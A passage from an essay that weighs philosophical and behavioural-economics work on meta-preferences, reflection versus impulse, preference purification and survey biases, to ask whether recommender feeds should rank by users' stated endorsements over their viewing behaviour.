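A person can disapprove of a pleasure without wanting to lose it. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) uses the term *meta-preference* for a preference about one's own preferences. It distinguishes four cases, based on whether a person likes or dislikes something and whether they like or dislike that fact about themselves. The four labels below come from the paper, and the examples are invented.

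| | She likes the content | She dislikes the content |
|---|---|---|
| She is glad that she does | Righteous pleasure: history videos | Righteous hatred: cruel pranks |
| She wishes that she didn't | Guilty pleasure: celebrity gossip | Guilty hatred: mathematics lectures |

Engagement-based ranking doesn't distinguish the pleasures a user endorses on reflection from those she doesn't. A ranking based only on her meta-preferences would distinguish them, but if she wishes she enjoyed mathematics lectures, it could also fill her feed with them even though they bore her.

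Ashton and Franklin add that people with a guilty pleasure do not necessarily want to lose it. They call a preference about one's future preferences *conative*. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to like them. A user could therefore enjoy gossip, feel embarrassed by it, and have no intention of giving it up. In Frankfurt's terms she has no volition against the desire, so a platform that removed the gossip could not claim to be acting on her will. A platform that surveys users only on whether a post was worthwhile could easily confuse her with someone who is trying to quit.

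Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender could tell users what it has inferred, such as a taste for 1970s musicals, and ask whether the inference fits how they see their own preferences. They also warn that a system built to obey meta-preferences might learn to change them, and then change users' ordinary preferences with their apparent approval. What people endorse is probably more stable than what they click on, but a feed could influence both. The proposal is conceptual, and they do not measure how common each combination is.

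### Why should the higher desire win?

Philosophers still discuss the objection that *Free Agency* (Watson, 1975) raised to Frankfurt's argument. Second-order volitions are themselves only desires, Watson wrote, so adding them to a conflict just increases "the number of contenders". Suppose the woman wants to watch the clip and also wants not to be moved by that desire. The second desire is about the first, but it isn't obvious why that should make it more her own than the first. She might not care which of her second-order desires wins, and a third-order desire in favour of one of them would only raise the same question.

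Frankfurt had expected this and answered that when someone identifies decisively with a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary if it merely meant refusing to consider higher-order desires. If the commitment, rather than the ordering of desires, is what makes a desire the person's own, then she can commit herself directly to a course of action.

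In a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness* (1987), Frankfurt compared decisive commitment to checking a sum. A person who has checked it and sees no reason to expect a different result can stop checking without being arbitrary. This is a good reply for someone whose mind is settled. It helps less with a user who disowns the clips every evening and watches them again the next day, because she might be giving in to weakness or might not have made up her mind.

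Watson himself distinguishes valuing from desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet without seeing anything good in it. For Watson, a person's values are roughly the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and honest with herself, define a good and defensible life. A desire has authority on his view when it comes from these values, whether it is first-order or higher-order. He adds that people usually ask which action is most worth doing, and only secondarily which of their desires they want to act on.

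The premise can still hold in this revised form, and in some ways the revision suits surveys. Whether a video was worth watching is a question about the video, so a user can answer it without a theory of her own desires.

But the revision also makes it harder to tell whose view a survey answer expresses. Watson notes that people value some activities only because they have an appetite for them. Few people would be glad to lose their hunger and live on tasteless capsules. Someone could likewise value half an hour of silly clips only because they make her laugh. A survey answer that considered only what she learned would leave out that value.

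Watson also describes attitudes that sound like values but are not. A man who grew up believing that divorce is wicked may still recoil from it when he no longer sees any justification for staying married. Watson treats this aversion as no more rational than a craving, even though the man expresses it in moral language. "What a waste of time" could be a similar attitude. On Watson's account, reflection has authority only when it expresses what the person now values, and he concedes that valuing is hard to define in terms of behaviour.

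### Which side are we on?

Economists who study self-control face a version of this problem. Schelling's *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (1982) begins with a scene from an early film of *Moby Dick*. The whale has taken Captain Ahab's leg, and sailors hold him down so that a blacksmith can burn the wound closed. Ahab knows what is about to happen and why, and he begs them to stop. Nobody watching doubts that they should continue, and later in the story he bears them no grudge.

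Schelling describes a traveller who expects to want to watch a film tonight and therefore asks for a hotel room without a television. People's wishes often change without this kind of conflict, as when a traveller who expects to want a film makes sure the room has a television. Schelling says that the person in conflict acts as if two selves took turns in command, with no referee above them to treat both fairly. The planner in Shefrin and Thaler's model weighs the satisfaction of every doer, but Schelling's traveller has no such planner. If one self asks an outsider for help against the other, the outsider has to decide, in Schelling's words, "which side we are on".

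It is often easy to decide which of a person's conflicting preferences to respect. If someone freezing to death in the woods is drowsy, no longer feels cold and asks to be left alone, we should ignore the request. We should also keep the car keys from a drunk friend, who will expect an explanation the next day if we don't. Schelling explains these cases by what is wrong with the person at the time. Someone half asleep cannot properly picture the consequences of staying in bed, and someone in a rage sees one consideration too vividly. He classes being absorbed in television as captivation, which a simple interruption will sometimes end.

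Schelling does not think the easy cases settle the rest. Some attempts to stop smoking are so likely to fail that it would be better to give them up. People who could bind themselves to a programme of exercise or piano practice might end up bored and regret it. He also doubts his own impartiality. He writes only when he is awake, so "the self that might prefer bed goes unrepresented", and he has a personal interest in other people behaving well and getting their work done. An engineer who decides during the working day what people should see late at night could be biased in the same way.

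Everyday speech doesn't settle which self is the real one. Posner (1997), in *Are We One Self or Multiple Selves?*, points out that in "I hate myself" the "I" is the self that judges, but in "I am not myself today" the "I" is the self that has fallen short. Daniel Read's *Which Side Are You On?* (2006), which takes its title from a question Schelling asked, challenges the usual presumption in favour of the far-sighted self.

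Cowen (1991), in *Self-Constraint Versus Self-Liberation*, distinguishes a *rule-oriented* self that imposes regularity from an *impulsive* self that favours spontaneity, rather than calling one of them rational. He sees no initial reason to assume that the rule-oriented self should win. It may well be better if it does in cases of alcohol or drug abuse, but someone who always suppresses her impulses can become frustrated and rigid. Each self may harm the other and give that harm too little weight, as a factory may ignore the smoke it sends over its neighbours. Cowen's extreme example of rule-following is Immanuel Kant, who regulated his meals, studies and bedtime to the minute and took care on his evening walk never to sweat or breathe through his mouth.

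Cowen also argues that the impulsive self, like the rule-oriented self, can plan ahead. During the Second World War, the sociologist Robert Merton studied listeners who responded to radio appeals to buy war bonds. Some telephoned at once to commit themselves before they had second thoughts. A user who follows forty comedy accounts at midnight may similarly be committing her more sober daytime self to that choice. Following an account is more deliberate than lingering on a clip, so a ranker that gave extra weight to deliberate signals could in this case strengthen the impulsive side.

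As Cowen says, his case rests on argument and anecdote, so it shows that overdiscipline is possible but not how common it is. Kant may also have thought his routine was worth what he gave up for it.

A defender of the premise can answer that reflection and impulse are not symmetrical. When a person reflects, she can take her impulses into account and decide to keep Friday evenings for rubbish television. When she is drawn to the next clip, she seldom considers Monday's work. This gives reflection an advantage, provided that she has actually weighed the pleasure she is about to condemn. Someone who has done so deserves more deference than someone who gives a low rating because low ratings feel responsible, though both may give the same rating.

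### When people act better than they judge

The philosopher Nomy Arpaly offers cases in which the considered judgement is mistaken. In *Unprincipled Virtue* (2003) she discusses Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery. Huck has absorbed the belief that this is theft. When he gets the chance to turn Jim in, he can't, and he blames himself for being weak. Arpaly thinks Huck acts well, and for a good reason, because he has come to see Jim as a person even though his explicit beliefs don't yet reflect this.

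Her example of Emily is closer to ordinary life. Emily has always believed that she should get a doctorate in chemistry. In graduate school she is restless and miserable. The work doesn't use her talents, and the people who are happy there are very unlike her. She notices all this but doesn't consider it when she deliberates. One day she quits on impulse and calls herself lazy. Years later she realizes that she quit because of those facts, and that they were good reasons to leave.

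If someone had surveyed Emily during her studies, she would have endorsed chemistry. A feed that followed her answer would have shown her more chemistry, even though her falling interest was the better guide.

Watson's account suggests a reply. Emily eventually endorses her decision to quit, so a later, better-informed judgement corrects her early one, and reflection still has final authority. This is fair, but a platform has to rank today's feed without knowing what its user will endorse in ten years. Arpaly's cases make it unsafe to treat every conflict between judgement and behaviour as a failure of behaviour, but they don't give the platform a way to tell Emily from a student who is simply avoiding hard work.

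### Calm people as judges of tired ones

Reflection usually happens when people are calm, and calm people can be bad at imagining how they will feel in "hot" states such as hunger, pain, anger and fatigue. Psychologists call this a hot-cold empathy gap, a term associated with the economist George Loewenstein.

Read and van Leeuwen (1998), in *Predicting Hunger*, asked office workers to choose a snack that would arrive a week later. When the snack was due in the late afternoon, when people would probably be hungry, 78% of those who were hungry when asked chose an unhealthy one, compared with 56% of those who had just eaten. When it was due right after lunch, the figures were 42% and 26%. Both hungry and full people seem to have made the mistake of projecting their present state onto the following week, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer hot judgements in general.

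A worker who has just had lunch may correctly foresee that she will crave chocolate next week, but order an apple because she has decided she would rather eat one. The experiment doesn't show which workers did this and which misjudged their future cravings.

Childbirth is a harder case. In a small study by Christensen-Szalanski (1984), women asked a month before labour tended to want to avoid anaesthesia. During active labour their preferences shifted towards pain relief, and a month after the birth they shifted back. The preference for avoiding anaesthesia was held on more occasions, and in calmer conditions. But a woman understands the pain more fully during labour than before or after, and that is when she has to bear it.

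The timing of a survey therefore matters. Meta, for example, asks about a Facebook video just after the viewer has watched it, when she is probably still in much the same state. If it asked the next morning, she would be calmer but would have partly forgotten what the evening was like. The two answers are most trustworthy when they agree. If they differ, the morning answer is not automatically the reflective one.

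### Observers and the "true self"

People who build feeds have to judge which of a stranger's desires are really hers, and psychologists have studied how people make such judgements. Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) report three studies in *Value Judgments and the True Self*, in which participants read about other people and judged how far those people's actions or feelings reflected their true selves.

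In the first study, participants were more likely to see a person's true self in behaviour they considered morally good than in behaviour they considered bad. The second study used issues on which liberals and conservatives disagree, and participants on each side tended to see the true self in whatever fitted their own values.

The third study tested whether people simply identify the true self with feelings, or with beliefs. In one version of the story, a man called Mark believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In another, he believes it is acceptable but has negative feelings about same-sex couples. A liberal would approve of the first Mark's feelings and the second Mark's beliefs. Participants tended to place the true self on the side they found good, regardless of whether that side was a feeling or a belief.

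The studies measured what observers think, so they don't establish that people lack a true self or that the observers were wrong about any particular person. But they give a designer less reason to trust his own confidence about what someone wants. If he feels sure that the woman doesn't *really* want outrage clips, that may be because he disapproves of outrage.

Someone who thinks endorsement should override behaviour could test that view by reversing the case of the outrage clips. A user might watch philosophy lectures to the end every night, rate them as pretentious rubbish, and wish she were the kind of person who enjoyed wrestling. On his view, the ranking must move her lectures down and wrestling up. If that seems wrong to him when demoting the outrage clips seemed right, he is ranking by the merit of the content. There may be good arguments for doing that, but they would not be about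 who the user really is.

Surveys remove part of this difficulty because the designer can ask users instead of guessing. But the designer still decides that users' answers should outrank what they watch, and the studies suggest that designers will find this most natural when they like what users say they prefer.

### A nurse, a teenager and a man who denies an interest

A nurse might watch half an hour of funny cat videos after her night shifts, then say in a survey on her day off that they are a waste of time. If the ranking system let that answer fully override her behaviour, it would show her documentaries after her next shift, when she may still want the cat videos.

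Schelling would ask whether exhaustion makes her overlook something at eight in the morning, and it probably does. But when she is rested, she may overlook how little she can take in after twelve hours on a ward. Watson's point about appetite also applies, since she may value rest and laughter even if she doesn't value cat videos. It would be better to ask her whether she wants the app to hold the videos back after a shift. If she says yes both on her day off and when she is tired, the platform has good grounds to act on her answer. If she laughs and says no, the videos are a guilty pleasure she means to keep, and her original survey answer was not a request to remove them.

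Suppose a teenager watches make-up tutorials and practises what she learns, but sincerely gives them the lowest rating in a survey. Her father has said for years that such things are for empty-headed people, and she has adopted the phrase.

Frankfurt and Watson would treat her case differently. On Frankfurt's theory, if she wants her interest in make-up to stop influencing what she does, that volition is her own wherever it came from. He says that someone else may be responsible for whether a person has the will she wants. Watson would ask whether she judges the tutorials worthless or only feels guilty because of how she was taught to see them. His question seems better here. But everyone's values came partly from other people, and many teenagers come to hold a parent's standards for reasons of their own. It matters more whether she would defend the standard after thinking about it, and she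 can give a rating from 1 to 5 without doing that thinking. Until she has done it, the hours she spends practising are at least as good a guide to what she cares about as the rating. Practising is more deliberate than most of the behaviour a feed records, although the platform has a record only of her replays.

The third user is a man who watches every episode of a series about gay couples but sincerely tells the platform that he has no interest in such programmes. Brown cites the real case of the BBC journalist Ellie House, who realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept recommending things that suggested it. Brown counts both volitional alignment and self-understanding as parts of authenticity, and here the two can conflict. If the platform follows the man's stated wishes, it removes material from which he might learn something about himself. Similarly, Brown says that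 House might never have seen those recommendations if she had been able to specify exactly what she wanted.

It would be just as rash to conclude that the man's behaviour has revealed the truth. He may like the writing, or watch because a friend does. Brown illustrates this danger with Farah, a fictional Muslim woman who considers herself progressive. Because her feed is full of conservative religious content, she infers that she has been behaving like a conservative, and she distances herself from her relatives. In fact, the platform chose the content mainly because of her neighbourhood.

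Brown also answers an objection by the philosopher Casey Doyle, who argues that people should not let algorithms settle what is in their own minds. Brown replies that House did not defer to the recommendations, which prompted a question that she then answered for herself. He suggests that platforms could raise such questions openly, by telling a user which groups seem to like the same things he does and asking whether he wants more of their favourites. This man might find such a message helpful, or he might be alarmed to receive it with his family in the room.

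Giving his denial modest weight would leave a few of the programmes in his feed, and he could keep watching them without explaining himself. Full override would remove them because of an answer he might withdraw a year later. He may also have no settled attitude that could be reflected in either his answer or his viewing.

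## Whether a consistent preference lies beneath inconsistent choices

The third premise is that a user has an endorsed preference that a good enough method could find, even though her clicks and answers vary with her mood and the time of day. On this view, those clicks and answers are like readings from a poor bathroom scale, which may show 70 kilograms one minute and 72 the next although the person standing on it has a definite weight. If she has no such preference, the platform cannot find one by asking more carefully.

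Economists have faced this problem since experiments began to show how easily circumstances change people's choices. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) describes an experiment in which Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler offered students coffee mugs. Some students chose between a mug and various sums of money. Others received a mug first and said at which prices they would sell it back. Both groups could leave with either a mug or the same sums, but the median value was $3.12 among the choosers and $7.12 among the sellers. Already holding a mug seems a poor reason to value it more than twice as highly, but we can't tell from this whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

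### Correcting people's mistakes

Many behavioural economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes. They try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, and use the result to measure what is good for her. The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls this *preference purification*. Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, call a decision bad if the person would have decided differently with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

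Treating a choice as a mistake works well in some cases. Energy companies sell the same product at different tariffs, and customers often don't choose the cheapest. Infante and colleagues accept that this is a mistake, because the prices rank the tariffs independently of anyone's judgement. Similarly, a feed user who taps on a headline promising concert dates and finds only advertisements has made a mistake by any standard. But there is no independent measure like price for ranking a comedy clip against a documentary.

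Bleichrodt, Pinto-Prades and Wakker propose one of the most careful methods of purification. In their example, a doctor must choose a treatment for an unconscious patient whose earlier answers to a survey about risky treatments contradict one another. They propose to estimate how far the patient exaggerates small probabilities and possible losses, remove those distortions, and base the choice on the preferences that remain. A platform is in a similar position to the doctor, since it must act now on someone's behalf with only a few rough answers to guide it.

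### A perfect reasoner in the cafeteria

Infante and colleagues argue that purifiers treat people as if each had an *inner rational agent*, with consistent preferences, inside a psychological shell. Inattention keeps information from the agent, limited cognitive ability causes errors in processing it, and weak self-control stops the agent from acting on its decisions. Purifying someone's preferences means working out what the agent would have done if the shell had worked better. No economist believes in a literal inner person, but the method works only if people have a capacity to form consistent preferences that their errors merely hide.

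To test this assumption, Infante and colleagues use Sunstein and Thaler's example of a cafeteria whose customers tend to choose whatever is at the front of the counter. Joe, one of the customers, takes whichever of cake and fruit is in front, and each time he would pay a little extra for his choice. The director wants to arrange the counter to suit Joe's real preference. Infante and colleagues therefore imagine SuperReasoner, who has Joe's tastes and feelings but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. If purification is sound, SuperReasoner's choice will show what Joe really prefers. They ask whether the position of the cake would still affect him.

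SuperReasoner knows how much the fruit would improve his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. He also knows that an item's position on the counter does not make it more valuable. He must weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there is always one correct way to do this. Like Joe, he feels inclined towards whatever is in front. He could resist this inclination if he had concluded that the other item was better, but if his reasoning does not settle the choice, he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. He too may then take cake one day and fruit the next, without making a mistake on either day.

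A purifier could answer that a rational person must either prefer one of any two options or be exactly indifferent between them, a property economists call completeness. Infante and colleagues doubt that rationality requires completeness but grant it for the sake of argument. SuperReasoner would then have to settle on a ranking, arbitrarily if necessary, but it would still not be one that Joe already had. Thoma (2026), in *The precision fallacy*, similarly argues that rationality may require a person to adopt a precise preference without determining which one.

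The thought experiment shows that someone can reason perfectly and still lack a definite preference. It cannot show how often this happens, but it raises a doubt about Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which every item has a definite value to System 2 (slow thinking). Infante and colleagues note that Kahneman describes slow thinking as brought in to help when fast thinking runs into difficulty. They see no obvious reason why slow thinking should be able to settle every choice by itself.

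### Joe at the counter and at the mirror

Hausman replied that purification needs no inner agent, because ordinary facts about Joe can show what he prefers. Suppose Joe generally cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman takes this as evidence that Joe values his health and appearance more than the pleasure of sweets, and therefore really prefers fruit. Joe can confirm or dispute this account.

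In *'On the Econ within'*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) answered by adding detail to the story. Their Joe consistently says that health, appearance and life's small pleasures all matter a lot to him. He admires people who keep their resolutions, but he also thinks it possible to be a slave to them. When he is hungry and the cake is in front of him, he weighs all this and favours the cake. Later, no longer hungry and looking at his waistline in the mirror, he regrets it. But if he had reached the counter with too little money for cake, he might have regretted that instead.

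To treat Joe's judgement at the mirror as his real preference, Hausman needs a reason to think that Joe weighed things wrongly at the counter. He could ask Joe which situation shows his true self, but Joe may answer differently at the mirror than at the counter.

This reply is strong if Joe sometimes regrets the cake and sometimes regrets the fruit. Hausman's case looks better if Joe regrets nearly every cake and never the fruit. A platform could look for that difference by asking the woman who watches outrage clips how she feels after evenings with them, then withholding them on some other evenings and asking whether she missed anything. If she is sorry only after watching, the platform has fairly good evidence of a settled preference. Most surveys about single items can't provide this evidence because they cover only what the user has seen.

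*Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* (2020) approaches Joe's case differently, defining a person's preferences by the values she has committed herself to. *Which Option is Best for Me?*, a short statement of the same proposal, applies it to people who acknowledge a self-control problem, and evaluates whole patterns of choice rather than single choices. On this approach, a user committed to keeping up with world affairs might keep that commitment in a week when she watched thirty comedy clips. Her rating of any one clip would be little evidence of whether she had kept it.

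### Coherence instead of an inner agent

The philosopher Lukas Beck thinks this debate stalled because defenders of purification denied that they needed an inner agent but didn't explain what purified preferences were instead. He bases his own explanation on a distinction between two kinds of rationality. A person is *procedurally* rational if she forms her attitudes by the right process, such as sound deliberation. She is *structurally* rational if her attitudes fit together, however she came to have them. For example, if she intends to reach a goal and believes a certain step is necessary and up to her, structural rationality requires her to intend to take it.

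Beck defines a person's purified preferences as the ones she would have if her attitudes met all the requirements of structural rationality but otherwise stayed as close as possible to her actual attitudes. Suppose the woman intends to learn Spanish this year. She believes she can do it only if she gives up her nightly clips, and she knows that this is up to her, but she still intends to watch them. Replacing that last intention with an intention to stop would make her attitudes consistent. Beck compares purification to tidying a room. It changes what is out of place and doesn't require a rational woman hidden inside the actual one.

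He acknowledges two challenges that would not arise if there were an inner agent. First, he must explain why preferences the woman doesn't actually have should be any guide to her welfare. Second, attitudes can often be made coherent in more than one way. For example, the woman could give up Spanish and keep the clips, which also requires only one change.

To meet the first challenge, Beck borrows from Hausman and the economist Michael McPherson the idea that preferences are evidence of welfare rather than what welfare consists of. They are good evidence if they concern the person's own welfare, rest on the relevant facts and are free of rational flaws. Beck finds it plausible that what a person would prefer if her attitudes were coherent can also be evidence of what is good for her as she is. To meet the second, he suggests using widely shared beliefs about what is good for people to break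 ties, such as the belief that health is usually good for them. He admits that the idea of closeness needs more work.

Beck's account avoids the implausible psychology, but it gives a platform little help with the hard cases. A rating from 1 to 5 doesn't show the woman's plans or what she believes about achieving them, so the platform cannot tell which change would be smallest. If its designers break a tie by assuming that Spanish is better for people than clips, they rely on their own view of a good life, and part of the appeal of ranking by endorsement was that they would not have to.

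### Four principles that conflict

Lecouteux, one of Joe's inventors, has since examined the problem more formally with Ivan Mitrouchev. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, use *context* to mean anything that influences a choice but that the economist considers irrelevant to the person's welfare. They state four principles, which in plain words are these:

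- *Normative individualism*: a person's own choices must support any claim about what is better for her. If she picks one option over another in every context, it is better for her, and if she never does, it isn't.
- *Choice context-independence*: she makes the same choice in every context.
- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for her is the same in every context.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: whatever she chooses in a context is better for her in that context.

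If her choices never vary, all four are consistent with one another. Under individualism, the option she always picks is the better one for her, so her welfare is the same in every context and her choices always match it.

Suppose she picks outrage clips at night and explainers in the morning, and the platform considers the time of day irrelevant. Consumer sovereignty implies that the clips are better for her at night and the explainers in the morning, but normative context-independence implies that the same option is better at both times. The two principles therefore conflict whenever choices vary with context. Individualism cannot settle the conflict, because she picks each option at one of the two times.

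To purify her preferences, the platform has to keep normative context-independence and give up consumer sovereignty. Her varying choices don't justify that decision. An earlier working paper, *Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics*, was subtitled "an impossibility result" but concluded only that it "might be impossible to offer a general strategy" for inferring true preferences from incoherent ones. This leaves room for success in particular cases. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev now propose a weaker form of sovereignty, called *consumer autonomy*, that makes some allowance for people's errors.

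The conflict follows almost directly from the definitions, and it doesn't depend on clicks. If we replace "chooses" with "endorses in a survey", the same two principles conflict whenever a person's answers vary with context.

### Monday morning and Friday night

A user might say on Monday morning that documentaries are worth her time and comedy clips are not, then say the opposite on Friday night. Her preferences may still be consistent, because a silly clip may do her more good after a week's work than before a meeting. If so, the clip's value to her depends partly on when she watches it, and the platform can rank each day's feed by the answers she gave on that day.

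Her answers conflict only if they are about the same feed. Read and van Leeuwen's snack experiment varied both when people chose and when they would eat. A platform could likewise vary when it asks and which feed it asks about. Here is one possible set of answers.

| | What she wants first on Monday morning | What she wants first on Friday night |
|---|---|---|
| Asked on Monday morning | Documentaries | Documentaries |
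| Asked on Friday night | Documentaries | Comedy |

Her preference about Monday is consistent, but she has given two answers about Friday, one on Monday and one on Friday. The platform might find that one of them rests on a mistake. On Monday she may have forgotten how tired she is at the end of the week, which would favour her Friday answer. On Friday she may have forgotten that she has an early start on Saturday, which would favour her Monday answer. If reminding her of these facts changes neither answer, there may be no third answer that is truer than both.

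The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel proposed a rule for such cases. As Infante and colleagues explain it, the planner sets aside choices that people made while their ability to attend, process information or carry out decisions was impaired. The planner then ranks two options only if the remaining choices agree, and leaves the rest unranked. With this user, the platform would rank Monday's feed by what she endorses, but it would have to order Friday's feed on some other basis, such as her behaviour or a setting she controls. The platform would also have to make the difficult decision of whether ordinary Friday tiredness counts as an impairment.

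A platform that simply pools survey answers settles such conflicts unintentionally, according to when the answers arrive. Suppose comedy clips get favourable answers from 20% of respondents in the morning and 70% at night, and documentaries get 50% at both times. If 80% of the answers arrive in the morning, comedy averages 30% and full override ranks it below documentaries. If 80% arrive at night, comedy averages 60% and ranks above them, even though opinions at each time of day are the same. Meta surveys randomly chosen sessions, so the hours when people use the app most will tend to supply the most answers, and to that extent behaviour influences even the survey average.

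Infante and colleagues would call such an average *regularisation*, which means fitting untidy data to a model. Their example is an economist whose model gives every job seeker one home. Some people have two homes and some have none, so he makes a more or less arbitrary decision about each of them. This does no harm as long as he doesn't claim to have discovered where they really live. Similarly, a platform can give a pooled survey score some weight without claiming that it is anyone's true preference, but the case for full override depends on that claim.

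Answers from before and after viewing raise a slightly different problem, because the user learns something in between. If she expected a recipe and got an advertisement, her later answer corrects a mistake. If she expected to dislike a film about Bach and was moved by it, she may have learned that it suited a taste she already had, or the film may have given her a new one. If it gave her a new taste, her earlier answer was accurate when she gave it. The later answer is usually the better guide to whether she should see more of the same, but it doesn't show that she wanted this all along.

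### Preferences that the question creates

People may also have no preference until someone asks. In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic reviewed the evidence for this and concluded that people often construct their preferences while answering, and that the method of asking affects the result.

The best-known evidence is *preference reversal*. With pairs of bets such as an 80% chance of $10 and a 10% chance of $90, many people choose the likely small prize but put a higher price on the unlikely large one. Hausman had suggested discovering preferences through experiments that present the options without bias. Infante and colleagues reply that neither choosing nor pricing is obviously biased, even though they produce different preferences. A platform could have the same problem if it asked some users to choose between two videos and others to rate each video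 separately.

A constructed preference can still be a good one. When the statistician Leonard Savage first considered a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, his answers broke the rules of rational choice that he himself defended. There were two choices:

1. $500,000 for certain, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000 with an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
2. An 11% chance of $500,000, or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

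Like many people, Savage preferred the certain sum in the first choice and the gamble with the larger prize in the second. In expected utility theory, the value of a gamble is the sum of its prizes' utilities, each multiplied by that prize's probability. If *u* stands for utility and winning nothing has a utility of zero, his first preference implies that 0.11*u*($500,000) is greater than 0.10*u*($2,500,000). His second implies the reverse.

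Savage then imagined the gambles as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets. Only tickets 1 to 11 mattered in either choice, and on those tickets both choices were between $500,000 for certain and a ten-in-eleven chance of $2,500,000. He found that he preferred the certain sum, so he reversed his second answer and wrote that he had corrected an error. Infante and colleagues argue that Savage had added a third preference to the two that conflicted, and used it to settle the conflict because he felt more confident about it. They see no reason to think that this was the only correct way to resolve it.

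Savage had still thought about his final preference and was willing to stand by it, so in that sense it was reflectively endorsed, even if it had not existed before he started. A supporter of the third premise can therefore drop the idea of a hidden preference and say that reflection produces a definite one. But then the user has to do the reflecting, and she is unlikely to reflect as Savage did when she taps a number after a video.

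This defence also doesn't cover most of the scores in a working feed, which are predictions about users the platform hasn't surveyed. If users construct their answers when asked, such a prediction may describe a judgement the user has never made, yet under full override the platform would still rank her feed by it.

### Preference, choice and welfare in recommender research

Khosrowi and Beck argue that research on recommender systems has largely failed to deal with these problems. In the usual account, a system estimates what users prefer and uses the estimates to recommend items that are good for them. This requires inferring what people prefer from what they choose, and what makes them better off from what they prefer. Khosrowi and Beck say that the field has no coherent account of how choice, preference and welfare are related, and that it relies instead on old economic theories that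 decades of work in behavioural science and philosophy have contradicted. They therefore question whether recommender systems have genuine information about the preferences that matter for welfare.

This criticism is compatible with Beck's defence of purification. Someone can believe that preferences are evidence of welfare under certain conditions and still object that recommender researchers haven't shown those conditions hold.

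A survey changes only the first step. The platform no longer has to assume that people choose what they want, but it has to assume that their answers express what they prefer. Beck's three conditions for good evidence help to show how much this improves matters:

- A click may have little to do with the user's own welfare. A question about whether a video was worth her time directs her attention to it, though she may still give a famine appeal a high rating for the sake of others.
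- She clicks before she knows what an item contains, and usually answers after she has seen it.
- Neither a click nor a single answer shows whether her attitudes are coherent.

Surveys therefore do better on the first two conditions but no better on the third. Khosrowi and Beck's criticism applies less to surveys at the first step. At the second step, it applies equally to surveys and engagement-based ranking, because a platform that satisfies a stated preference still needs a reason to think that doing so makes the user better off.

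The platform could try to avoid the second step by asking users about their welfare directly, for example whether an evening on the app left them feeling better. But Infante and colleagues point out that judgements of happiness vary with context too. When people assess their satisfaction with life, they give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about.

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) takes a more practical approach, proposing that a travel recommender make a more cautious suggestion, or none at all, when it is unsure whether a suggestion would leave someone better off. A travel app can make no suggestion and let the user decide where to go, but a feed has to put something first. When a user has no settled preference, the platform therefore has to choose the order on other grounds.

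## Whether survey answers report what people endorse

The fourth premise is that a platform can use surveys to find out what a user's settled preferences are. But her answers may differ from her behaviour for reasons other than impulse. In Stafford's example, a man says he loves classical music but has played Taylor Swift for 847 hours in the past year. He may be trying to impress his friends, or he may sincerely see himself as a classical listener and hope to become one. He may also be telling the truth, because someone can love concertos and still play pop songs while doing the dishes.

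### Four ways an answer can miss

Respondents sometimes give answers they know to be false because the truth would embarrass them. This *misreporting* is the clearest form of social-desirability bias, and it always introduces error into a measure of endorsement. Suppose a user enjoys celebrity gossip and sees nothing wrong with that, but says in a survey that gossip videos waste her time. The platform then shows fewer of them to her and, through its predictions, to users who behave like her. Collecting more answers won't correct the error if the same things embarrass most people.

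A user gives an *aspirational answer* when she sincerely says she wants documentaries but watches comedy. Her answer is wrong if the platform asked what she would watch, but it may be right if the platform asked what she would like her feed to contain, because people can endorse a standard that they fail to meet. A platform that surveys people to learn what they endorse can't dismiss such answers as bias, since they may be accurate.

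Some aspirations are less considered than that, though. Many people would like to speak Japanese, but few have thought about what they would give up to learn it. Similarly, a user who asks for documentaries might withdraw the request if she thought about losing half her comedy. In that case, her answer overstates what she endorses, and a feed that followed it would fill up with films she doesn't open and wouldn't miss.

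*Misprediction* means wrongly predicting one's own later reaction. A user may expect to enjoy a daily economics lecture and find the third one dull, or expect to regret an evening of comedy and wake up glad of it. When her survey answer rests on such a forecast, the answer is wrong too, and this error favours content that sounds better in a description than it turns out to be. An aspirational respondent need not make this error, because she may know that she will probably watch comedy.

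*Selection* can distort a feed even if every answer is accurate, because the people who answer differ from those who don't. Suppose a platform surveys 200 heavy users and 800 light users about news analysis. Of the heavy users, 80% want more of it and 30% reply. Of the light users, 30% want more and 5% reply. The platform gets 60 replies from heavy users, 48 of them favourable, and 40 from light users, 12 of them favourable. Support is therefore 60% among those who reply, but 40% among all 1,000 users.

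Yu and colleagues' correction for unequal response rates recovers the 40% here, but it fails if the light users who reply are keener than light users overall. If 20 of those 40 replies came from people who wanted more, while the share among all light users was still 30%, the corrected estimate would be 56%.

### Films for tonight and films for later

The classic evidence that people ask for worthier things than they consume comes from choices rather than surveys. In *Mixing virtue and vice*, Read, Loewenstein and Kalyanaraman (1999) gave people real choices between highbrow and lowbrow films. Some picked all their films at once, so they would see most of them later, while others picked each film just before watching it. According to an account quoted in The Washington Times (2010), participants chose three films from 24, watched one immediately, and watched the others two and four days later.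 Most included *Schindler's List* in their three, but most did not choose it for the first day.

People who chose in advance picked more highbrow films than people who chose one at a time. Read and colleagues found a similar difference in a second experiment that used instant-win lottery tickets and tickets for a later prize draw. They explained the difference by people's tendency to discount delayed rewards steeply, which makes an easy film most attractive when people are about to watch it.

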